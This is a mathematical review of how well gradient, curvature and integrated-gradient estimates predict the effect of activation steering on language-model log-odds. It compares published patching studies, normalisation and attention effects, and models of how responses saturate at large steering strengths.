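| Directional agreement, d′, SNR | Activations on training pairs | Steerability of a dataset at one layer |
| Linear accuracy | Activations and the output matrix | Steering effect for a concept |
| Classifier of Fan and colleagues | First tokens of a steered run | Label of one steered response |
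| Slope gᵢ·v | One forward and one backward pass on the prompt | Change in log-odds on that prompt |

No published study seems to compare gᵢ·v with the measured effect of steering, prompt by prompt. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) has a similar theoretical basis. It uses a first-order expansion to motivate its predictors for steering with directions from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to break activations into separate features. But it describes these approximations as motivational only, and its experiments evaluate statistics of the features and their activations.

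The missing comparison would need little compute. For Braun's 36 datasets, with 500 test prompts each, it would take 18,000 backward passes, plus the steered runs that already supply the measured effects. One could then count how many of the prompts that move the wrong way at strength 1 have a negative slope at zero. The gradient would be enough to identify these prompts before steering the model. The others would start in the right direction and turn back, so predicting their reversal would require the curvature.

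## Curvature: how large the error is and how to correct it

The first-order formula treats the slope g·v as constant while the edit grows. In a transformer the slope changes along the way, and the second derivatives of the margin give its initial rate of change. Let H be the Hessian, the d × d matrix whose entry in row i and column j is ∂²M/∂hᵢ∂hⱼ. One more term of the Taylor expansion gives

M(h + αv) = M(h) + α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv + Φ

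where Φ is the remainder. The number vᵀHv is the curvature along v, and the error of the first-order estimate is ½α² vᵀHv + Φ. On a prompt with a slope of 0.2 and a curvature of −0.6, a small edit moves the margin in the right direction. At strength 1, however, the predicted change is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, if the remainder is negligible.

### The size of the remainder

Write δ for the whole edit αv. The remainder is an integral over the path from h to h + δ:

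Φ = ∫₀¹ (1 − t) δᵀ[H(h + tδ) − H(h)]δ dt

Suppose that the Hessian changes by at most L₃ per unit of distance along this path. The part of the integrand after (1 − t) is then at most L₃ t|δ|³, and since the integral of t(1 − t) from 0 to 1 is 1/6,

|Φ| ≤ L₃ |δ|³ / 6

Doubling the strength multiplies the quadratic term by four and this bound by eight.

In the two-dimensional example, with h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the curvature vᵀHv is −0.138. The second-order estimate is therefore −0.566 + 0.634α − 0.069α².

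| α | First-order margin | Second-order margin | Exact margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.068 | −0.001 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 2.60 | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 5.77 | −1.11 | 1.87 |

The quadratic term removes nearly all of the error at strengths of 1 and 2, but it overcorrects at 10. The predicted margin peaks at α = 4.6 and falls below its starting value by α = 10, although the exact margin has risen.

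For a fixed direction of length 1, the largest third derivative of the margin along that direction can serve as L₃. In the example it is 0.027 for strengths up to 10, so the remainder is at most 0.036 at α = 2 (the actual value is 0.015), 0.56 at α = 5 (actual 0.38) and 4.5 at α = 10 (actual 2.98).

Nobody can compute L₃ directly for a full model, but Zhang and Wang estimated it for single attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention. They computed the Hessian's product with δ at the start, middle and end of each edit, and used the fastest change between neighbouring points as their estimate. The product may change faster somewhere between those points, so the estimate may be too low. The bound based on it held in 82 per cent of cases for GPT-2 and 95 per cent for Gemma-2-2B.

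In GPT-2 the median estimate fell from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last, and the failures were concentrated in the first layer. An edit at a late layer passes through fewer nonlinear operations, which would explain the fall. Gemma-2-2B showed no such trend, so editing at a late layer doesn't guarantee a small remainder.

### Normalisation

After the last layer, only the final normalisation bends the response. With RMSNorm and gains of 1, differentiating the margin twice along v gives

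vᵀHv = −2 (g·v)(ĥ·v)/|h| − M |v⊥|²/|h|²

where ĥ is the unit vector along h and v⊥ is the part of v perpendicular to h. In the example the two terms are −0.152 and +0.014.

Both terms arise because the edit changes the activation's length. The larger term here comes from the component of v along h. If that component is positive, the activation grows longer as α increases, and each further step of the edit has less effect. Relative to the first-order estimate, the size of this term is α(ĥ·v)/|h|, the length added along h as a fraction of the activation's length. In the example at α = 1, this added length is 12 per cent, so the term reduces the estimated effect by 12 per cent. The other term arises because even a perpendicular push makes the activation slightly longer, which shrinks any margin the model already had.

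### Attention

An attention head scores each position by taking the dot product of a query vector from the current position and a key vector from the position being scored. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If only one score changes, its weight follows the logistic curve, which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

The gradient is misleading in a flat region. Suppose a position's score is 8 below the level at which it would get half the weight. Its weight is then 0.0003, and the slope of the weight is also about 0.0003. If an edit raises the score by 10, the true weight becomes 0.88. The first-order estimate is 0.004, and the second-order estimate is only 0.02, because the curvature at the starting point is tiny as well.

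*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) identifies this saturation as one reason attribution patching misses components with large effects. The paper reports many such misses among queries and keys in Pythia-12B. It corrects for saturation by recomputing the softmax exactly for each changed query or key and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute in total than two forward passes.

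The remedy doesn't carry over easily to steering. It works for a patch that changes one query or one key, but an edit to the residual stream changes queries, keys and values together, in every head of every later layer. If an edit moves both the query q and the key k, the score becomes

(q + Δq)·(k + Δk) = q·k + q·Δk + Δq·k + Δq·Δk

and the last term is already second order in the edit, before softmax adds any curvature.

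Steering does shift attention in practice. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) added steering vectors to the queries and tracked the small set of tokens that normally receives 80 per cent of a head's attention. These tokens frequently lost a large part of their share, and did so more often at higher strengths. Luo and colleagues chose queries partly because the change in each attention score then has a simple formula, which it lacks when the vector is added to the residual stream.

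Kramár and colleagues describe a further failure, which occurs when the effects through two paths nearly cancel and a modest error in one causes a large relative error in the total. Suppose the vector raises the margin by 1.00 through the residual stream, and the later layers' responses lower it by 0.80, so the true change is 0.20. If the gradient overstates the layers' response by 20%, it gives −0.96 instead of −0.80, and the estimated total is 0.04, a fifth of the true change.

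One way to reduce this problem is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time setting the gradient through one layer to zero, and then average the absolute values of the results. This helps find important components, but taking absolute values discards the sign, which is needed to predict the effect of steering.

### Gated units and long answers

In the feed-forward networks of the Llama and Qwen models, each unit multiplies two numbers that both depend on the residual stream. Its output is SiLU(p) × q, where SiLU(p) is p times the logistic function of p. Suppose p = 2, q = 3, and the edit raises both by 1 per unit of strength α. At α = 1, the first-order estimate of the change in output is 5.03, while the true change is 6.15. The product of the changes in SiLU(p) and q accounts for about 1.10 of the 1.11 shortfall, and the curvature of SiLU accounts for only about 0.02. The output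 of a gated unit can therefore be curved even where its activation function is almost straight.

Multi-token answers add curvature at the output. If every logit changed linearly with α, the second derivative of a token's log-probability would be minus the variance of the logits' slopes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. In the earlier example with "Yes", "No" and "Maybe", that variance is 0.18. It is the same for "Yes" and "No", so it cancels in their margin.

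For longer answers, the variances add up along each text and no longer cancel. If two answers have 20 and 5 tokens after they diverge, and each token has a variance of 0.18, the curvature of the preference log-odds is about −2.7. This lowers the log-odds by 0.34 at a strength of 0.5 and by 1.4 at a strength of 1. When the answers differ a lot in length, the error can be serious even if the steering barely changes any single prediction.

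### What attribution patching can show about steering

Most of the evidence about the size of these errors comes from attribution patching, which uses the same formula with δ equal to the difference between two stored activations. This evidence is relevant to steering but not conclusive, because the edits differ. A patch moves the residual stream to a value the model produced on another prompt, whereas h + αv may be far from any value the model produces. A patch is also specific to one pair of prompts. It can be a larger edit than steering at strength 1, since the steering vectors in Braun's data were much shorter than the individual differences averaged to make them. Most tests also patch single heads or neurons instead of the residual stream.

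In an early test, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) compared estimated and true effects for the connections between components of a small attention-only transformer that completes Python docstrings. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variance in the true effects (R² = 0.27). Syed and colleagues inferred from the slope of the best-fitting line, 0.531, that the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects.

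With so much scatter, the slope can't establish that the estimates are too large. The slopes of the two possible regressions multiply to R², so regressing the estimates on the true effects would give a slope of 0.51, which suggests that the estimates are too small. Better evidence comes from moving gradually from one activation to the other for the worst outliers. The effect followed a concave curve, so its initial slope overstated the total effect. Still, on two of three tasks, ranking connections by the estimates identified the known important ones better than a much slower method based on actual patching.

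Normalisation was an obvious possible cause of the error, and Nanda had called it "a particularly thorny nonlinearity". Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing LayerNorm from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation in each normalisation with a constant, one at a time, fine-tuning the model after each replacement. They then patched the residual stream before each layer of GPT-2 Small on 480 prompts from the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Each prompt names two people and stops just before naming the one who is being given something. If John is giving Mary a drink, the correct next word is "Mary".

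Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate. The error per layer was on average 0.026 higher than in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Removing LayerNorm did reduce the error of direct logit attribution, which measures a head's direct contribution to the logits while holding the final normalisation fixed, from 49 per cent to zero.

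LayerNorm therefore matters for the direct path to the output, but other nonlinearities seem to dominate when an edit still has many layers to pass through. This conclusion isn't certain, because the fine-tuned model had to compensate for the missing normalisation and may have become more curved elsewhere.

### Using the gradient at the midpoint

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, take the gradient at the midpoint of an edit instead of at its start. For steering this means

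M(h + αv) − M(h) ≈ α g(h + ½αv)·v

where g(h + ½αv) is the gradient in a run steered at half strength. The quadratic term cancels, because the slope at the midpoint already includes half of the change in slope. The error is at most α³/24 times the largest third derivative along v, a quarter of the bound on Φ. In the example, the midpoint estimate of the margin is 0.43 at α = 2, 1.14 at α = 5 and 1.33 at α = 10.

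Tanyel and Ayvaz copied the residual stream at the last position, after the last layer, from one prompt's run into another's. The patched model then gives the same output as the run that supplied the copy, so the true change is known exactly. They compared the average change on each task with the average midpoint estimate. Across thirteen models, the median difference ranged from 0.05 to 3.8 per cent. Errors on individual prompts can cancel out in the averages, so estimates for single prompts may be worse.

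The errors also matched the theory. On most tasks each pair of prompts appeared in both directions, so averaging the gradients at the starting points is the same as averaging the slopes at both ends of every path, which is the trapezoid rule. To leading order, the trapezoid rule's error is twice the midpoint rule's and has the opposite sign. The signs were opposite in 880 of 882 cases, and the median ratio of the midpoint error to the trapezoid error was −0.52, close to the predicted −0.5.

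A fourteenth model, Gemma-2-9B, fitted less well because it passes its logits through a function that levels off at large values. Removing that function eliminated most of the discrepancy.

The approximation was much less reliable inside the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a single direction for each of more than 18,000 combinations of layer and sentence region, and copied only the activation's coordinate along that direction. This resembles steering, except that the strength varies with the prompt. They also used gradients to calculate the largest first-order effect any direction could have. At 4,894 combinations, at least one of three training runs produced a direction whose effect exceeded this maximum, mostly by changing attention weights.

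These gradients came from the midpoint of the full patch, but the quadratic term cancels only when the gradient is taken at the midpoint of the edit being predicted. Some of the excess may therefore be second-order error that a gradient taken halfway along the trained direction's own edit would have removed.

### Errors in larger models

Zhang and Wang ran a much broader test on seven models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used IOI prompts, factual questions, and prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the completion should be a later year. To get the second activation, they swapped names in the IOI prompts and replaced one token with a random one in the others. They measured the output by the log-probability of the correct next token.

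The error for each task is the mean absolute error of the estimates for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. First-order errors ranged from 7 to 69 per cent over fourteen combinations of model and task. The table gives eight of them, with the errors after a second-order correction in one step or in five.

| Model and task | First-order error (%) | One correction step (%) | Five correction steps (%) |
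|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The error depends more on the task than on model size. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 20 per cent on IOI and 53 per cent on factual questions.

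A separate set of measurements on factual prompts is closer to steering because it includes patches to the whole residual stream. For these patches, the median error, now relative to each patch's own effect, was 45 per cent on Pythia-410M and 42 per cent on GPT-2 Small. For patches to single attention heads, it was only 4 to 7 per cent. A single head's output is a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it is a much smaller edit.

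In feed-forward neurons, the activation function seems to cause most of the error. Zhang and Wang found that the median error in Pythia-2.8B was 35 per cent for patches made before a neuron's activation function and 6 per cent for patches made just after it. These results conflict with their own view that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component, and that the component's own curvature is a poor guide to the error.

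They tested a local correction of ½f″(z)δ², where f is the activation function and z its input, and it produced errors above 750 per cent. As written, the formula omits the rate at which the log-probability changes with the neuron's output, so its failure is weak evidence about local curvature. The disagreement matters less for steering, because an edit to the residual stream reaches every later neuron before its activation function is applied.

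### A score for unreliable estimates

Dividing the size of the quadratic term by the size of the first-order estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|)

For steering, δ = αv, and the score becomes α|vᵀHv| / (2|g·v|). A small score means the largest omitted term, the quadratic one, is small compared with the estimate. At a score of 1, the quadratic term is as large as the estimate and can cancel or double it.

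Zhang and Wang prove how closely the score tracks the true relative error |E|/|g·δ|, where E is the error of the first-order estimate. Let ρ = L₃|δ|³/(3|δᵀHδ|), the bound on the remainder divided by the quadratic term. If ρ is below 1,

(1 − ρ)R ≤ |E|/|g·δ| ≤ (1 + ρ)R

In the two-dimensional example, this gives:

| α | Score | Range allowed for the relative error | Actual relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
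| 2 | 0.22 | 0.19 to 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.37 to 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.38 to 1.80 | 0.62 |

The score is proportional to α, so calculating it at one strength gives its value at every other. It reaches 0.3 at α = 0.6|g·v|/|vᵀHv|, which is 2.8 in the example. At that strength, the first-order estimate of the change is 37 per cent too large.

The threshold of 0.3 comes from a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, in which Zhang and Wang looked for estimates that were wrong by more than half. The score flagged 40 per cent of the components. It caught 89 per cent of the bad estimates (recall), but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad (precision). These figures imply that about 16 per cent of all the estimates were bad, compared with about 3 per cent of those that passed, so a pass is much more reliable than a flag.

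The score worked far better for larger effects. When Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, a bad estimate scored higher than a good one more than 97 per cent of the time on every model they checked. When g·δ is close to zero, the absolute size of the quadratic term is more informative, because the score can be huge even though the absolute error is negligible.

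The score can be low even when saturated attention causes a large error. In the earlier example, the score for the attention weight alone is about 5, which is a clear warning. But if the margin is the sum of this weight and a linear path that contributes 0.1 per unit of the edit, the score falls to 0.02, because the linear path enlarges the denominator and adds no curvature. The estimate still misses 0.88 of a total change of 1.88.

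### Correcting with a Hessian–vector product

The curvature vᵀHv can be computed with two backward passes, without building the full matrix H, which has almost 17 million entries for a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The first pass computes g and keeps a record of the computation. The slope g·v is a single number that depends on h, so the second pass can differentiate it with respect to h. This gives the vector Hv, whose dot product with v is the curvature. Zhang and Wang measured a running time about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

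For whole residual-stream patches on factual prompts, the Hessian–vector product correction reduced the median error from 45 to 14 per cent on Pythia-410M and from 42 to 14 per cent on GPT-2 Small. It also reduced the error more than repairing attention alone. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, it lowered the error from 4.4 to 1.0 per cent, while a reimplementation of the two remedies by Kramár and colleagues lowered it to 2.9 per cent.

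For example, one head in GPT-2 Small ranked seventh by its true effect on the IOI task, but the first-order estimate was 4.4 times too small and ranked it 27th. The head's score of 1.32 marked the estimate as unreliable, and the correction moved the head up to 12th.

Correcting only the flagged components saves compute. On the same task, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 per cent of the full correction's benefit with 28 per cent of its compute.

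Zhang and Wang describe calculating the patching corrections for all components from one joint product. They define the correction for component i using only δᵢᵀHᵢᵢδᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is that component's block of H, but a joint product also contains the interactions δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ with every other component. These interactions aren't part of the effect of a single patch. When a steering vector is added at many positions, all the edits happen together, so the interactions are part of its effect and one joint product gives the correct quadratic term for any number of positions.

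Two steered runs can replace the extra backward pass. For a small strength ε,

vᵀHv ≈ (M(h + εv) + M(h − εv) − 2M(h)) / ε²

With ε = 0.5, the example gives −0.137, close to the true value of −0.138. If ε is too small, rounding errors in the model's arithmetic are larger than the difference.

A single correction can make the estimate worse. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, it raised the error from 22 to 47 per cent. The edits were so large that the second derivative at the starting point no longer described the rest of the path, as in the two-dimensional example at α = 10.

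Dividing the edit into K equal steps and recalculating the gradient and curvature at the start of each reduces the error. Each step has a remainder of at most L₃|δ/K|³/6, so the K remainders add up to at most L₃|δ|³/(6K²). Five steps therefore make the bound 25 times smaller, and on Pythia-410M they reduced the error to 18 per cent. In the two-dimensional example at α = 10, five steps give a predicted margin of 1.79, compared with −1.11 for one step and an exact value of 1.87.

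### Integrating the slope along the path

The change in the margin equals the slope added up along the whole path:

M(h + αv) − M(h) = ∫₀^α g(h + tv)·v dt

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it is exact for an edit of any size. The first-order formula uses the slope at t = 0 throughout the interval, and the midpoint formula uses the slope at t = α/2. The integrated gradients method averages the slope at several points between 0 and α. Each point requires a forward and a backward pass through the steered model.

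The table compares these methods for the two-dimensional example at α = 10.

| Method | Backward passes | Predicted margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the start | 1 | 5.77 |
| Gradient and curvature at the start | 2 | −1.11 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 1 | 1.33 |
| Five gradients, each in the middle of a step | 5 | 1.85 |
| Five steps with gradient and curvature | 10 | 1.79 |
| Running the steered model | 0 | 1.87 (exact) |

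In Zhang and Wang's tests, taking five second-order steps and sampling ten gradients each required ten backward passes. The two methods' results were statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks, and the second-order steps did slightly better on the other two. Sampling gradients separately for every head becomes slow in large models. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so sampling ten gradients per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, and a single task takes about 25 days on one GPU.

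Sampling more gradients did not always reduce the error. On the IOI task with Pythia-410M, ten gradients left an error of 17.3 per cent and thirty-five left 18.5 per cent. On factual questions with the same model, ten gradients reduced the error only from 68.7 to 63.9 per cent. The average slope should converge on the exact effect as the sampled points move closer together, so smooth curvature can't explain why the error stops falling. Either the log-probability changes abruptly between neighbouring points, or the measured patch differs from the path that Zhang and Wang integrated over. They don't explain the discrepancy. Their range of 7 to 69 per cent therefore measures the total disagreement between estimates and patches, and curvature may cause only part of it.

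None of these corrections saves compute for a single vector, prompt and strength, since one forward pass through the steered model gives the exact margin. A Hessian–vector product is worthwhile for predicting the margin at many strengths, because the same g·v and vᵀHv apply at every moderate α. Unlike the gradient, it has to be recomputed for each new steering vector, so with a thousand candidates one can rank them by g·v first and calculate the curvature only for the best few.

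## Large strengths: where the response bends and levels off

The slope and curvature at zero strength describe only the start of the curve of log-odds against steering strength. Further out, measured curves bend and then level off. One explanation is that large edits push activations out of the region the model learned to process. But normalisation alone would produce a curve of much the same shape, because it limits the effect of a long vector.

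### A linear law and its range

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* derives a straight line from the linear representation hypothesis, according to which models represent concepts as directions in activation space. An activation is then a sum

h = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

where dᵢ is the direction of concept i, βᵢ is the amount of that concept in h, and different directions are nearly perpendicular. The log-odds of a concept are a linear readout of the activation, as in logistic regression, with weights proportional to the concept's direction. Steering along that direction then gives the linear law described earlier, in which the log-odds change in proportion to α.

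The straight line follows from the linear readout alone, and the other assumptions only set its slope. Any smooth model responds linearly close to zero strength, with slope g·v, so a straight line at small strengths isn't evidence for the hypothesis. Unlike the first-order formula, the law predicts that the line continues to large strengths and has the same slope on every prompt.

The law also covers prompts that contain examples of the behaviour. With N examples,

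log-odds = aα + b + cN^η

where η is below 1 because each further example adds less. If a = 1, b = −4, c = 1 and η = 0.5, an unsteered model needs 16 examples to reach even odds, and a model steered at strength 1 needs 9. The study fits all four constants to measured behaviour. It therefore tests the shape of the curve but doesn't predict the slope from the model's weights, as the gradient does.

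The main tests used five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, three on psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, and two on nihilistic beliefs. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B (steered at layer 12), Qwen-2.5-7B (layer 14) and Gemma-2-9B (layer 20). Prompts contained up to 128 examples. At strengths left out of the fit, predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98 for Llama and Qwen and 0.97 for Gemma. A further test on Llama-3.1-70B also gave a correlation of 0.98.

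On the smaller Llama model, the pattern held for strengths from −3 to 3 on the first three sets and from −1.5 to 1.5 on the nihilistic ones. Beyond these ranges, the probability of the persona's answer moved towards 0.5, even when the prompt contained many examples. A difference-in-means vector at strength 1 covers the distance between the two group means, so the pattern held up to 1.5 or 3 times that distance, depending on the set.

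These correlations are weaker evidence for a straight line than they look. They compare probabilities, and log-odds of 4 and 6 give nearly the same probability (0.982 and 0.998). They also compare averages over 100 sampled prompts, so they don't test whether the slope is the same on every prompt. According to the study, the law fits averages better than raw data.

Averaging probabilities over prompts can make a response look curved even when each prompt's log-odds change linearly with strength. Suppose two prompts both start at log-odds of −2 and have slopes of 0.5 and 1.5. At strength 4 their log-odds are 0 and 4, and their average probability is 0.74. This corresponds to log-odds of 1.05, whereas a single prompt with the average slope would have reached 2. One therefore has to look at the log-odds of individual prompts to see whether a model's response bends.

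### Three regions and a model of decay

Xu and colleagues measured the log-odds at strengths beyond the linear range, using the same layers of Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. Their data were psychopathy questions, open-ended prompts about seeking power, and prompts for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. They describe a linear region at small strengths, a transitional region where the trend changes, and a convergence region where the curve flattens. The same pattern appeared when they scaled a LoRA adapter or a direct change to the weights instead of a steering vector.

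They explain the bend with an activation manifold, a low-dimensional set near which a model's ordinary activations lie. The remaining layers process an activation reliably only if it is close to this set. In the notation used here, their model is

log-odds = (aα + β) D(α) + b, with D(α) = (1 + (α − m)²/L)^(−p)

The factor aα + β is the linear readout. D measures the validity of the steered activation. D equals 1 at strength m, where the edit is supposed to bring the activation closest to the manifold, and decreases on either side. L sets the scale of the decrease, and p sets its rate. Positive and negative strengths have separate values of m, L and p.

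The exponent p determines what happens at large strengths, where the product αD scales as α^(1−2p). The log-odds level off at b + a√L if p = ½, fall back towards b if p is larger, and keep rising slowly if p is smaller.

The fitted curves had an R² above 0.95 in most settings, with a low of 0.83. However, the formula has nine constants, six of them in D, and requiring the two halves to meet at zero removes only one. A formula this flexible can fit many curves that bend on each side of zero, whatever makes them bend, so the close fit is weak evidence for the manifold explanation.

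Xu and colleagues also took curves fitted to the training prompts and applied them unchanged to the test prompts. The table gives R² for difference-in-means vectors.

| Model and data | Fitted to training prompts | Refitted to test prompts | Training curve applied to test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, psychopathy | 0.97 | 0.89 | −0.14 |
| Gemma, power-seeking | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gemma, AxBench | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
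| Qwen, psychopathy | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Qwen, power-seeking | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen, AxBench | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The shape of the curve carries over to new prompts better than its constants do. On Gemma's psychopathy questions, the training curve predicted the test results worse than a horizontal line through the mean of those results. Differences in slope between prompts would cause such poor predictions, but on AxBench, which has only eight test prompts per concept, chance may also contribute.

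The fitted constant a is not an estimate of g·v. The two halves of the curve have different constants, so their slopes can differ at zero, where a smooth model has a single slope. For example, with a = 1, β = 2, L = 25 and p = ½ on both sides, and m = 1 for positive strengths and −1 for negative ones, the slope is 1.06 just above zero and 0.91 just below.

Xu and colleagues say that the response is linear while |α − m| is much smaller than L, but in their formula, the squared distance (α − m)² must be small compared with L. For example, if L = 100 and |α − m| = 20, the distance is only a fifth of L, but D has already fallen to 0.2 for p = 1.

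### Normalisation produces the same curve

After the last layer, with RMSNorm and gains of 1, the margin is

M(h + αv) = √d w·(h + αv) / |h + αv|

where w is again the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. Let h⊥ be the part of h that is perpendicular to v. Steering leaves h⊥ alone and changes only the part along v, so Pythagoras' theorem gives

|h + αv| = |h⊥| √(1 + (α − m₀)²/L), with m₀ = −h·v/|v|² and L = |h⊥|²/|v|²

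Substituting this length into the margin gives

M(h + αv) = (aα + β) (1 + (α − m₀)²/L)^(−½), with a = √d w·v/|h⊥| and β = √d w·h/|h⊥|

This is Xu and colleagues' formula with p = ½ and b = 0, and the derivation does not use a manifold. Here D depends only on the length of the steered activation. D equals 1 where the activation is shortest and falls as the activation lengthens.

In the two-dimensional example, with h = (3, 4), w = (2, −2) and v = (1, 0), h⊥ has length 4, L is 16 and m₀ is −3. The formula gives the exact margins, 0 at α = 1 and 1.87 at α = 10. The decay model would fit measurements of this curve perfectly, even though no activation in the example is more valid than another.

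The match is exact only for steering applied after the last layer. Xu and colleagues steered about halfway through each model, where the edit also changes what the later layers compute. So their data don't show that normalisation causes the bend, but a good fit to their formula can't rule it out.

### The limit at very large strengths

For edits at earlier layers, Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove what happens as the strength grows without limit. The final activation is

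h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is the sum of all the updates that the later layers add in the steered run. Each layer normalises its input before processing it. However long the residual stream becomes, the normalised input keeps the same size, so the layer's update stays below a fixed bound. The sum R(α) is then bounded too. The term αv has no bound and eventually dominates, so

RMSNorm(h + αv + R(α)) → RMSNorm(v) as α → ∞

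and the limit in the negative direction is RMSNorm(−v). The proof assumes the usual arrangement, in which every layer normalises its input, and a steering vector that is not zero at any position. It needs no assumption about concepts or about how the model was trained.

In the limit, the logits are the output matrix times RMSNorm(v). Neither the prompt nor the later layers affect them. With gains of 1, the margin tends to

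M∞ = √d w·v/|v|

which is 2.83 in the example. The approach is slow, and the margin is still only 2.61 at α = 50.

Applying the logit lens to the steering vector alone also gives M∞. The lens predicts the slope at zero poorly, but it becomes accurate at very large strengths. Computing the final level therefore takes only one multiplication by w.

A steering vector can raise the log-odds at small strengths and lower them at large ones. If g·v is positive but M∞ is lower than the unsteered margin, the log-odds must rise at first and fall later. This could easily happen with the function vectors that Nadaf studied, which steered well from early layers but decoded to incoherent tokens under the logit lens.

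The final level also limits the range of α over which the first-order estimate can be accurate. In the example, the straight line reaches 2.83 at α = 5.4. The exact margin never reaches that value, so the estimate must be too high by that point.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested their predictions for twelve concepts on eleven models with 9 million to 8 billion parameters. They usually added the vector at a middle layer. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens were usually related to the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "geometric" for mathematics. They were related less often when the vector was added at an early layer. This would be expected if the output is the logit lens of the vector, because the lens is unreliable in early layers.

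They also measured cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, on a million tokens of web text. It rose as the strength moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at large strengths, as expected if the output no longer depends on the prompt. These results support the idea that the output stops depending on the prompt in the limit of large strength, but they don't show that normalisation is the main cause of a bend at strengths of 2 or 3, where the prompt still affects the output a great deal.

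### Why answers may return to chance

The limit may explain why the probability returns to 0.5 in *Belief Dynamics*. In each persona dataset, the persona's answer is "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half. Suppose strong steering makes the output the same for every prompt, with log-odds of 1.5 for "Yes" over "No". The persona's answer then has a probability of 0.82 on the first half and 0.18 on the second. The average is exactly 0.5, as it would be for any other log-odds.

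An average at chance therefore doesn't imply that the log-odds have returned to zero, because the model may strongly prefer "Yes" whatever the question. Damage from activations outside the usual region could also make a model ignore the question, so this result is consistent with both explanations. Reporting the two halves of the questions separately would at least show whether the model no longer prefers either answer or prefers the same one throughout. It would also show whether a strength of 10, the largest in the study, is enough to approach the limit.

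### Probabilities that rise and fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also report non-monotonic effects. As the strength increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then declines, while the probability of a few tokens keeps rising. They prove this for their simplified model without normalisation. In that model, each concept is a separate set of tokens, each prompt contains tokens from only one concept, and the model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.

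In that model every logit is a linear function of α, and so is the log-odds between any two tokens. The probabilities rise and fall because each one also depends on the other tokens' logits. For example, "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" might have logits of 2, 1 and 0, which steering changes at rates of 1, 0 and 1.5 per unit of α.

| α | Probability of "Yes" | Log-odds of "Yes" over "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1 |
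| 1 | 0.74 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 9 |

The probability of "Yes" rises and then falls as "Maybe" becomes more likely, but the log-odds of "Yes" over "No" rise in a straight line throughout. So a peak in a token's probability isn't evidence that the first-order formula for the log-odds has failed. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found such peaks for most of the concept-related tokens they tracked in the eleven real models. The log-odds in those models may also bend, but the peaks alone don't show that they do.

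### Angle and length

Adding a vector changes both the direction and the length of an activation. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates these effects in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The experiments steer each model at three quarters of its depth, using difference-in-means vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity.

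Linear classifiers trained to recognise each concept from only the direction of an activation did nearly as well as those trained on the whole activation, while classifiers trained only on its length performed close to chance. The length therefore carries little information about the concept, but it could still affect how the model responds to an edit.

To measure the angle, they use the cosine between the steered activation and v. If h starts out perpendicular to v, reaching a cosine c by addition requires a vector of length

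α|v| = |h| c/√(1 − c²)

Rotating h towards v while keeping its length fixed can produce the same angle. Rotation shrinks the part of h perpendicular to v, whereas addition leaves that part unchanged. The table gives the lengths as multiples of |h| for the four cosines in the study.

| Target cosine | Length of the added vector | Length after addition | Perpendicular part after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
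| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

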